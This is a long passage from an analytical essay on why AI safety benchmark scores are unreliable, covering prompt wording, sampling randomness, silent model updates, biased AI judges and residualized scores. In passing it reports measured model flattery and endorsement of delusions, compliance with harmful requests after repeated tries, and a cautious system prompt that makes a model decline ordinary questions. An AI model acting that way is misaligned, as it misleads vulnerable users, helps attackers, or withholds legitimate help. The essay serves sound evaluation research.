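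On balance, the sceptics have the better case when recent models get clear instructions and a sensible scoring method. Wording then usually causes little error compared with the differences between strong and weak models. It can still change the ranking of two models a point or two apart, and people comparing the newest models often care about differences that small.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of ability. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the effect of formatting on safety scores as not yet demonstrated. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* attributes a tiny share of variance on the safety benchmark AILuminate to prompt wording, but this refers to the wording of the judges' prompts, not those of the tested models.

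*Mind the GAP* (2026) comes closer. It measured how often six models with access to tools avoided harmful actions (the safe rate). Stating the request explicitly instead of giving only the goal made a significant difference for just one model, GPT-5.2, whose safe rate changed by 10 points. Changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) had a much larger effect. The safe rate differed between a prompt that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use by 21 points for the least sensitive model and 57 points for GPT-5.2.

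### When a new condition is a new test

Averaging over conditions makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. Kishore counts a paraphrase as a new instrument if it changes what is being measured, for example by adding a criterion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* is stricter and requires prompt variants to keep the task, the content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same. Four variants that met this standard gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU.

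Even replacing words with synonyms can change what a question tests. In one of Kostić and colleagues' examples, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of Maslow's theory, so even a person who knows the theory might hesitate. Some of the 7.7-point drop on MMLU probably comes from questions that the rewording made worse. Larger models lost more on MMLU, as one would expect if they had known more of the original terms.

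Changing from multiple choice to open answers is a bigger step. A multiple-choice sycophancy question includes the flattering answer as an option, while the open version requires the model to produce the flattery. The average of 33.7% and 53.3% is 43.5%, which doesn't describe how the models behave in either format. Chat users rarely offer a model lettered options, so the open-ended score is more relevant for a chat product, provided the judge is sound. Similarly, a map-reduce scaffold that drops the answer options gives the workers a different task, and safety instructions in a system prompt are part of the product under test.

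A tester can reduce the effect of wording with little extra work by writing 20 templates in an afternoon and giving each one 500 of the 10,000 fresh items. This takes no more answers than using a single template. The templates need to differ in more than a few words, because near-copies would affect a model in mostly the same way. Scaffolds take longer to build and there are fewer to sample, so a tester may have only one. In that case, the tester can make a reliable claim about the model in that scaffold, but not about the model in general.

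## Random outputs and models that change behind the same name

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. People call this nondeterminism, and it can have two causes. The model may pick its words partly at random, independently each time, and a long test averages out that randomness. Or the provider may have changed something between two tests, and then every answer in the second test comes from a different system.

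### Randomness in each answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a number zᵢ for each candidate token i and picks one at random with probabilities

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, their probabilities become 69% and 31% at 0.5. At zero, the software takes the most probable token.

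*The Instability of Safety* measured how often this randomness changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. Four small open models each answered 876 such requests 20 times, using five random seeds (starting points for the random number generator) at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests got more than one label.

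| Temperature | Requests with more than one label in five answers (average of four models) | Single answers from Llama 3.1 8B that match the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 90.3% |

Flips like these hardly affect an average score. Suppose that 19.4% of requests were coin tosses between a safe and an unsafe answer, and that the rest always got the same answer. The standard error from the coin tosses would be about 0.7 percentage points for a score based on 876 requests and 0.2 points for one based on 10,000. Many of the flips were also only between refusal and partial help. Counting partial help as unsafe, instead of giving it a third label, lowered the average flip rate over 20 answers from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting it as safe lowered the rate to 11.4%.

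Random answers are therefore the least serious objection to a long safety test, although when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers often adds more noise than the choice of questions. Flips between refusing and complying matter more if an attacker can repeat a request. In 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs, the model complied fully at least once, and in the median case an attacker would need about two tries. To measure that risk, a tester would have to score each request by whether any of several answers was unsafe.

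### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

Testers often set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, but some requests still got more than one label at that setting. The judge caused some of these flips, giving mixed labels to nine requests even though Qwen 2.5 7B had answered each with identical text five times. Other flips came from the computer's arithmetic.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Such small differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the same point in two runs of one model. In one run, "know" had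 a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the order of the sums changes mainly because the number of requests a server handles together varies. The fastest way to split up the sums depends on the size of this batch, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The paper disputes the common explanation that the order changes because a graphics chip (GPU) does many sums in parallel and they finish unpredictably. The researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight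 as New York City.

When the software added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this method took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, a program for running models on servers, has since adopted the method, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

Hardware and batch size also affect scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model in a common 16-bit number format, accuracy across the 12 combinations had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on a 30-question maths competition and 1.0 point on a set of 500 maths problems. A 32-bit format nearly eliminated the variation on both tests, but it takes about twice the memory and time.

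Rounding errors seem to act mostly as extra answer noise, so the 9-point spread from hardware probably doesn't mean that some machines suit a model better than others, a problem that more items would not fix. In another of the paper's experiments, the models answered the competition questions at a temperature of 0.7 on six setups, in the same 16-bit format. The standard deviation between setups was 0.6 to 1.7 points, depending on the model, with 16 runs per setup, and 0.2 to 0.9 with 64 runs. On average it fell by slightly more than half, about what the square-root law predicts for four times as many answers. If some setups had consistently given a model higher scores, the spread would have levelled off. Six setups are too few to rule out a small consistent effect.

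### Changes that affect every answer in a run

A provider can change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), system prompt, safety filters or default settings and keep the same name. Testing more items doesn't reduce the effect of such a change on the score. Suppose a model gives safe answers 90% of the time in June and 87% in July, and a tester uses 10,000 fresh items each month. The standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points, so the tester can be sure that the model changed. But even if the tester had used a million items in June, June's score would still have been about 3 points too high for July.

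In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A judge marked good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In August 2025, the model that OpenAI offered as gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the ratio for the model offered under the same name was roughly reversed.

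Fourteen conversations are not many, but a reversal that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark run, so the testing procedure could have differed slightly. However, ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, which makes that explanation unlikely too. Because only one of the two models changed, their relative scores also changed.

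To study how often such changes happen, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which programs reach a model, at ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, about two of 30 models would change between tests run a month apart.

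Many of those changes may not have affected safety, because the method can detect a single step of extra training and can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. All but three of the changes were to open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights.

A model's behaviour can change even if its weights don't. Chauvin and colleagues also describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

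Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes similar changes to a coding tool in 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed this on 7 April after users complained. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The model names stayed the same throughout, and the changes didn't affect programs that used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

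Those changes affected coding quality, but reasoning settings can also affect safety. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice did about as well on alignment questions as one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the difference, so switching reasoning off probably matters much more than shortening it. Kaplan had damaged this model on purpose, and commercial models may be less sensitive to the reasoning setting.

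### Retesting a model that may have changed

A teacher's true effect also varies from year to year, but averaging several years makes sense if it varies around a fairly constant level. The models released under one name may have no such level. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name deepseek-chat had pointed to ten documented releases in 19 months, so an average of a year's monthly scores would mix about six models. For gpt-5-chat-latest, averaging the August and October scores would suggest a model with about as much good behaviour as bad, which describes neither version.

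Models are also replaced quickly. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, retired a model dated March 2024 from its own API in September 2025, after about 18 months. A teacher would receive one or two annual scores in that time. A single large test already deals with sampling error for a model, so later rounds mainly show whether the model has changed.

Fresh items are awkward for that purpose. The most precise comparison gives both versions the same questions, but after a silent update the old version is no longer there to answer a new batch. The tester needs its saved answers to old questions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, therefore recommends testing each update on a permanent set of items as well as a fresh one. It defines drift as

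D = Pr(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

where g is the type of outcome, such as answering or declining, for a request x. The tester estimates D from the permanent set.

D will usually be above zero even if the model hasn't changed, because its answers vary randomly. Kaplan's solution is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. In an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Kaplan cites, repeated answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. D also misses updates that make changes in opposite directions within one type of outcome, or that make an answer more harmful without turning it into a refusal, so the tester still has to score what the answers contain.

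### Snapshots and the system that people use

The usual remedy for drift is to test a snapshot, a fixed version of a model with its own name, and this can work well. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they followed from June to December 2025. These endpoints gave them 6.9 endpoint-years of data, so by the rule of three the rate of detectable changes was probably below about 0.4 per endpoint per year, half the average for all providers.

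However, outsiders have to take the provider's word that a snapshot is fixed. Žatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, notes that a provider can alter batching, numerical precision, safety filters or the routing of requests without changing the version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. If those requests had reached a system that scored ten points lower on safety, the overall score would have fallen by up to 1.6 points, however many items the test contained.

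Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documents and APIs of nine providers. Five providers documented snapshots that users could select and keep using. Only Anthropic named the exact snapshot behind its safety results, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. No provider gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. Such a check is technically possible, since Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which lets a tester later confirm that the version is identical.

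Even a fixed snapshot may not be what the public uses. Seven of the nine providers also ran a chatbot, and none disclosed which snapshot was behind it. A chatbot also has its own system prompt and filters, which can greatly change how the model behaves. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o through the API and in the ordinary chat window. Bad behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API, although OpenAI offered that endpoint for studying how the chat version behaves. The chat version suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the chat window than through the API. Testing only through the API would therefore have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

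Testing the chat window is slow. Research assistants had to copy every message by hand between the simulated user and ChatGPT, and they completed 28 conversations. OpenAI could automate this test, but an outside tester has to choose between running thousands of conversations through an API that may behave differently and running a few dozen on the system people use.

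## Errors of the AI judges that score the answers

A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but it can't tell whether a long reply to a question about poisons gives real help. A person who takes a minute per answer would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to mark one model's answers to 10,000 fresh questions. An unlimited supply of open-ended items is therefore of little use without automatic scoring, which usually means an AI judge. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AI judges as a scalable alternative to people but warns that their reliability is mixed and that they may be biased for some kinds of answer.

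One judge often marks the entire test, so any consistent bias it has affects every item. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety testing, compares two candidate judges on the same 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o judged that the tested models had complied with the harmful request in 12.1% of turns, while GPT-5.2 put the figure at 4.7%. The gap comes from 14 turns that only GPT-4o marked as compliant.

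The scoring instructions can matter as much as the model. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares seven safety judges using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest kappa, 0.668, was between two judges that ran on different companies' models. The lowest, 0.033, was between two judges that both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different instructions. One of these gives a graded score instead of a verdict, so the cut-off chosen to turn that score into a verdict may explain part of their disagreement.

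### The terms that survive unlimited items

Suppose j judges each mark n items, using w wordings of the same instructions. In a slightly simplified form of the formula in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, the variance of the average score is

V(score) = V(item)/n + V(wording)/w + V(judge)/j + V(item × wording)/(nw) + V(item × judge)/(nj) + V(wording × judge)/(wj) + V(remainder)/(nwj)

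As n grows without limit, every term with n in it disappears and this remains:

V(wording)/w + V(judge)/j + V(wording × judge)/(wj)

Messing estimated these components for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard. Four models answered 36 of its prompts, giving 141 usable answers, each counted as an item. Three judges marked every answer as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. About 94% of the answers were safe, and most of the variance came from borderline cases where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

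| Source of variance in the average score | Share | Do more items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% | No |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% | Yes |
| Item-by-judge disagreement | 16.7% | Yes |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% | No |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% | No |

These shares apply to a score averaged over three judges and five wordings. With one judge and one wording, the judge terms are larger, and by a rough calculation from the table, unlimited items would lower the standard error by only about a tenth. Messing projects that using three wordings and three judges on the original 141 items would lower it by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full set of five wordings, three judges and eight repeats costs 120 times as much as the simplest design and lowers the standard error by only another 5%. Without raising the total cost, trading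 items for judges lowers it by only 9%.

Three judges are too few to measure the spread between judges precisely, although the judge terms still made up 68 to 83% of the variance when Messing left out any one of them. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work, and Messing has accepted a job at Google DeepMind, but the finding doesn't obviously favour either organisation. AILuminate used several judges in its first version but now uses a single evaluator, which MLCommons trained to give the same answer the same verdict every time. That removes the noise between repeats, but any leniency in the evaluator would still affect every item.

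### Narrower intervals around the wrong value

The usual error bars leave out the judge's errors, so they become more misleading as a test grows. If a model gives safe answers 90% of the time, and the judge recognises every safe answer but also passes a fifth of the unsafe ones, the judged score centres on 92%. The usual 95% interval would contain the true 90% about four times in five with 100 items, about 40% of the time with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

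Messing showed the same effect with real data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Three AI judges, each with five wordings, scored 4,676 of these matches. Messing took the average over all 15 combinations as the target and checked how often a 95% interval from a single combination contained it. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, so they became less reliable with more data. Intervals that counted judges and wordings as sources of error contained the target at least 95% of the time.

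Developers can also benefit from the remaining error by trying many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions of it on Chatbot Arena. Messing estimated how many points a developer could expect to gain on the Arena's Elo rating scale from 27 tries by luck alone.

| Scoring method | Gain on the 4,676 matches | Gain at 3,464 votes per model |
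|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 points | 10 points |
| One judge, one wording | 56 points | 41 points |
| Three judges, five wordings | 32 points | 7 points |

More votes remove most of the advantage under human voting but much less of it under a single judge.

### Judges that reorder models

The largest share in the AILuminate table, the choice of judge, matters a great deal for a fixed pass mark but much less for a residualized safety score. Let q₁ be the share of safe answers that the judge marks as safe and q₀ the share of unsafe answers that it marks as unsafe. If a model's true safe rate is θ, its judged rate is

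p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

The lenient judge in the example has a q₁ of 1 and a q₀ of 0.8, so true rates of 90% and 80% become judged rates of 92% and 84%. If q₁ and q₀ are the same for every model, the judged rates are a linear function of the true ones. When an analyst refits the capability line to the judged scores, each residual is 0.8 times the true one, so the models' order by residual doesn't change. The judge shrinks the differences between models, but more items can compensate by reducing the noise.

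Judge errors distort comparisons most when their rates differ between models. Suppose the judge marks a fifth of model A's unsafe answers as safe but half of model B's, perhaps because B tends to put a warning before the harmful part. If both models are safe 90% of the time, A scores 92% and B scores 95%, and unlimited items would only make the false three-point gap look certain. Messing's analysis does not estimate this model-by-judge interaction.

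Anand estimates the interaction between model and judge, though for general chat quality and not for safety. Like the interaction between model and scaffold, it limits the reliability that unlimited items can reach with only one judge. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt settings each) on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges included an outdated one, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate, so Anand also calculated the limit for the six current judges alone.

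| Question set | Limit with nine judges | Limit with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Anand's own set | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The figures for current judges are respectable, and better scoring methods can raise them. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised its limit from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched material. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of for a score, raised the limit to 0.986 in a smaller experiment with 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a tester has to run every comparison in both orders. Replacing AI judges with people might increase the error. On a set of article summaries, human experts disagreed about which systems were better roughly three to five times as much as AI judges did, relative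 to the real differences between systems.

Other tests give mixed results. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that three different models ranked first on MT-Bench, depending on which of five judges scored them. A Qwen model tied for first when it judged itself, but the full panel ranked it last. On MindEval, which has a more specific scoring guide, four of the five judges ranked the models identically. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that comparisons between models were stable across several grading methods, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

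The most worrying evidence comes from attacks designed to make models produce harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety judges with thousands of human labels. The judges were often little better than chance, and their accuracy depended on which model had written the answer and which attack had produced it. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The overall figures therefore understate the judges' accuracy on an ordinary test, but the differences in accuracy between models could still change a ranking.

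### Judges that make the same mistakes

If judges err independently, averaging the scores of several judges reduces the error. In Kishore's simulated data, averaging five runs of one prompt on one model raised the generalizability coefficient (G) only from .74 to .78. Using three models once each raised it to .87, and combining three models with four prompts raised it to .93. The size of these gains depends on how much the judges' errors overlap, which has to be measured in real data.

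Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective number of related items works for judges too:

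9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = about 2.2

The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would provide only as much as about 2.6 (1/0.39). The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On tasks of this kind, ten people would have provided as much information as four to six independent votes.

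These figures describe verdicts on single items, not the average score over a long test. If nine judges make the same mistakes but pass as many bad answers as they fail good ones, the mistakes cancel over thousands of items. They don't cancel if the judges share a lean in one direction, and Kohli found signs of such a lean. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of the mistakes were calling something a contradiction when it wasn't, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels.

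Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same provider. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer, and Anand's open-weight judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them. The 2025 paper also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may improve the verdicts while making them less independent.

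Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used teacher value-added scores as a yardstick to study errors that models share. They gave 16 models transcripts of primary-school maths lessons and asked them to rate the teaching. The models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled those of trained observers. When Hardy and Kim kept only the cases where three models agreed, the ratings were often a poorer match for how much the pupils had learned. Value-added scores are noisy, so a close match with ratings of single lessons is unlikely, but the noise doesn't easily explain why agreement between models would make the match worse.

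Without an outside check, a tester can't tell whether two models that agree are both right or both wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes this point about AI oversight in general.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

The standard reply to all this is to have people mark a sample of the answers, measure the judge's error rates on that sample and correct the full score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this by turning the formula for the judged rate around:

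θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the lenient judge, this gives (0.92 + 0.8 − 1)/0.8, which is the true 90%. But the tester has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from the human labels. Lee and colleagues show that as the number of test items grows, the interval's width comes to depend only on the number of those labels.

A related method, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), takes the average difference between the judge's marks and the human marks on m labelled answers and subtracts it from the judged score. The variance of the result is

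p(1 − p)/n + V(judge's mark − human mark)/m

With unlimited items, the first term disappears. The lenient judge is wrong on 2% of all answers, always in the same direction, so the variance in the second term is about 0.02. With 1,000 human labels, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. Without the judge, the same 1,000 labels would give a standard error of 0.95 points, so unlimited judged items roughly halve the standard error in this example. The tester would need about 2,200 human labels to match the 0.3 points that 10,000 perfectly marked items would give.

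This gain is real but shrinks when the judge is less accurate. Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the tested model, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This may often be the case when the newest models are tested.

Comparing models takes still more labels because the judge's error rates may differ from model to model. Measuring those rates once and applying the same correction to every model works if the rates are the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption with q₁ + q₀ − 1, a measure of judge quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.38 for answers from one small model and 0.09 for answers from another. In one comparison, the shared correction made the wrong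 model look better, with high apparent confidence. In simulations, a large enough difference in judge quality made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

The safe course is to have people label a sample of answers from each model. Labeling 1,000 answers from each of 30 models means 30,000 labels, which would take 500 hours at one a minute. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, and Lee and colleagues' method treats human labels as correct.

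### Scoring by rule

A tester can avoid judges by choosing items that a program can mark. In Messing's analysis of the multiple-choice test MMLU, an answer key did the marking, so none of the variance came from judges. About 80% of the variance in the average score came from differences between questions, which is the kind of error that fresh items remove.

A program can also score some safety behaviour, such as whether an agent attacked an outside server or changed a file it had no permission to touch. It can't easily tell whether an agent's email amounts to blackmail, and searching for particular phrases brings back the crude scoring that made older tests so sensitive to prompt wording. Using only rule-based items therefore gives a steadier score but covers a narrower range of behaviour.

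Rule-based scoring also leaves the other sources of error in place. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents 89 computing tasks and checks the results with automatic tests. Its published intervals count only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also counted the choice of tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, treated the tasks as a sample and found that 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs of agents were statistically indistinguishable. Because the benchmark has only 89 tasks, adding new ones would help separate some of these models. It would not reduce the interaction between model and scaffold, which had a standard deviation of 3.5 points in Messing's estimate. For comparison, ranks 5 to 13 on the leaderboard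 were only five points apart.

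## What subtracting capability does to reliability

Items, prompts, updates and judges cause errors in both capability and safety scores, and a residualized safety score contains both sets of errors. Subtracting capability also removes what the two scores have in common, which is mostly real differences between models. A safety test can therefore be very reliable while its residuals are not.

### How the share of error grows

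Put S and C on a scale where each has a variance of 1 across models. Let R_S and R_C be their reliabilities, and let r now stand for the observed correlation between them. On this scale the fitted line has a slope of r, so the residual is S − rC and its variance is 1 − r². Suppose for now that the tester knows the line exactly, although a line fitted to few models adds error of its own. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the error variance in the residual is

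(1 − R_S) + r²(1 − R_C)

Dividing this by 1 − r² gives the share of error, and taking that share from 1 gives

reliability of the residual = (R_S + r²R_C − 2r²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose a safety score has a reliability of 0.90, so 10 of every 100 units of its variance are error, and a capability score has a reliability of 0.95. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the regression line accounts for 64 units (0.8²) and leaves 36. Those 36 include all 10 units of the safety score's error, because capability can't predict them, plus 3.2 units from the capability score's own error. So 13.2 of the 36 units are error, and reliability falls to 0.63. If the correlation is 0.3, the line accounts for only 9 units, about 10.5 of the remaining 91 are error, and reliability is 0.89, almost what it was before the subtraction.

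| Correlation between safety and capability | Reliability of residual if R_S = 0.90 and R_C = 0.95 | Reliability of residual if both are 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

Most testers would be delighted with two scores that each had a reliability of 0.95. But if the scores correlate at 0.9, error still makes up nearly half the variance in the residual left after predicting one score from the other.

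Real scores from psychology show the same pattern. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* (Khng and Lee, 2014) analysed results from 178 pupils in Singapore, aged about 14, who pressed a key to show how many symbols were on a screen. The task is harder when the symbols are misleading, as in "222", where the right answer is 3. To measure how well each pupil ignored the misleading digits, Khng and Lee predicted reaction times on these trials from reaction times on easier ones and took the residual.

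The reaction times had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93. But pupils who were fast on one kind of trial were also fast on the other, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.89 for two sets of easy trials, and the residuals had reliabilities of only 0.05 and 0.25. Khng and Lee also divided each reaction time by the pupil's accuracy. The new scores were just as reliable as the old ones but correlated at only 0.71 and 0.66, and their residuals had reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.77. The researchers calculated these figures with the conventional formula and did not retest the pupils, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but don't independently confirm it.

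Low reliability also limits what a residual can predict. A score's expected correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For the least reliable of these residuals, that limit is about 0.22, so even a perfect link between a pupil's self-control and some other behaviour would appear as a weak correlation. A residualized safety score with that reliability would be a poor predictor of how a model behaves in use.

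### The dispute over difference scores

Researchers in education and psychology argued about difference scores for decades, mostly about pupils' gains between two tests. The test theorist Frederic Lord wrote in 1963 that "the difference between two fallible measures is frequently much more fallible than either" (quoted in Raeissi Dehkordi, 1988).

Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, examined both plain gains and "residual gains", which are second scores minus the scores the first test predicts. They concluded that researchers who ask about gains would usually do better to frame their questions in other ways. They wrote that luck is very hard to rule out when someone's residual gain is unusually large. They also objected to calling a residual a corrected gain, because it usually discards some genuine change. Their usual advice was to keep the two scores separate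 in the analysis. For AI models that would mean publishing safety and capability scores side by side, which at least keeps the error in one from getting into the other.

The best-known defence of gain scores came later, when Williams and Zimmerman (1996) pointed out in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that few people had measured the reliability of gains and that most of the criticism rested on formulas with convenient assumptions. Textbooks assumed that scores were equally spread out on both tests, which makes differences look least reliable. If the second test has a much wider spread, the difference is mostly the second score and is nearly as reliable. This is a good defence of plain differences, but it doesn't help residuals, because a regression line already adjusts for the spread of the two scores and the ratio of their spreads doesn't appear in the residual formula.

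Their other main point does apply to AI tests. The correlation between two scores depends on how noisy they are, so it won't stay the same when the tests improve. In an example by the psychologist Carl Bereiter, which Raeissi Dehkordi also quotes, two tests with reliabilities of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.70 give a difference with a reliability of 0.33. Raising both reliabilities to 0.90 raises the difference's reliability only to 0.53, because the two tests also correlate more closely when there is less noise. If the correlation had stayed at 0.70, the difference's reliability would have reached 0.67.

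Adding test items has the same double effect. In the earlier example, the reliabilities were 0.90 and 0.95 and the correlation was 0.8. If half of the error in each score comes from the choice of items and half from the choice of prompt, unlimited items would raise the reliabilities to about 0.95 and 0.97 and the correlation to 0.83. The residual's reliability would rise from 0.63 to 0.77. If all the error came from items, it would rise to 1. Subtraction therefore doesn't make perfectly measured scores less reliable, but it increases the share of variance due to any error that extra items don't remove, here from 5% in the safety score to 23% in the residual.

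Williams and Zimmerman accept that many gain scores are unreliable in practice, but they argue that a score isn't unreliable just because it is a difference. The table above is consistent with this. A gain score's reliability depends on quantities the tester has to measure.

### When one prompt disturbs both scores

So far we have treated the errors in the two scores as independent. Cronbach and Furby call two scores "linked" if the same conditions affect both, for example when a person takes both tests at one sitting. AI testers often link their scores too. Wang and colleagues, for example, replaced developers' published capability figures with their own measurements, made through the same harness (the program that sends questions to a model and collects its answers) as their safety tests.

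Subtracting capability can cancel an error that affects both scores. Suppose the line that predicts safety from capability has a slope of 0.5, and an awkward prompt template lowers one model's maths capability score by 4 points and its safety score by 2. Its predicted safety score also falls by 2, so the residual doesn't change. But if the template lowers only the capability score, the residual rises by 2 and the model looks safer because it did worse at maths.

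Some conditions push the two scores in opposite directions. Cronbach and Furby's example is a test that measures reading speed and comprehension on the same passage, where people tend to gain on one at the expense of the other. Similarly, a system prompt that stresses caution could make an AI model refuse harmful requests more often but also decline some ordinary questions in the capability test. If safety normally rises with capability, the lower capability score reduces the model's predicted safety while its actual safety score goes up, and the two errors add together in the residual.

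With linked scores, the error variance in the residual becomes

(1 − R_S) + r²(1 − R_C) − 2rq

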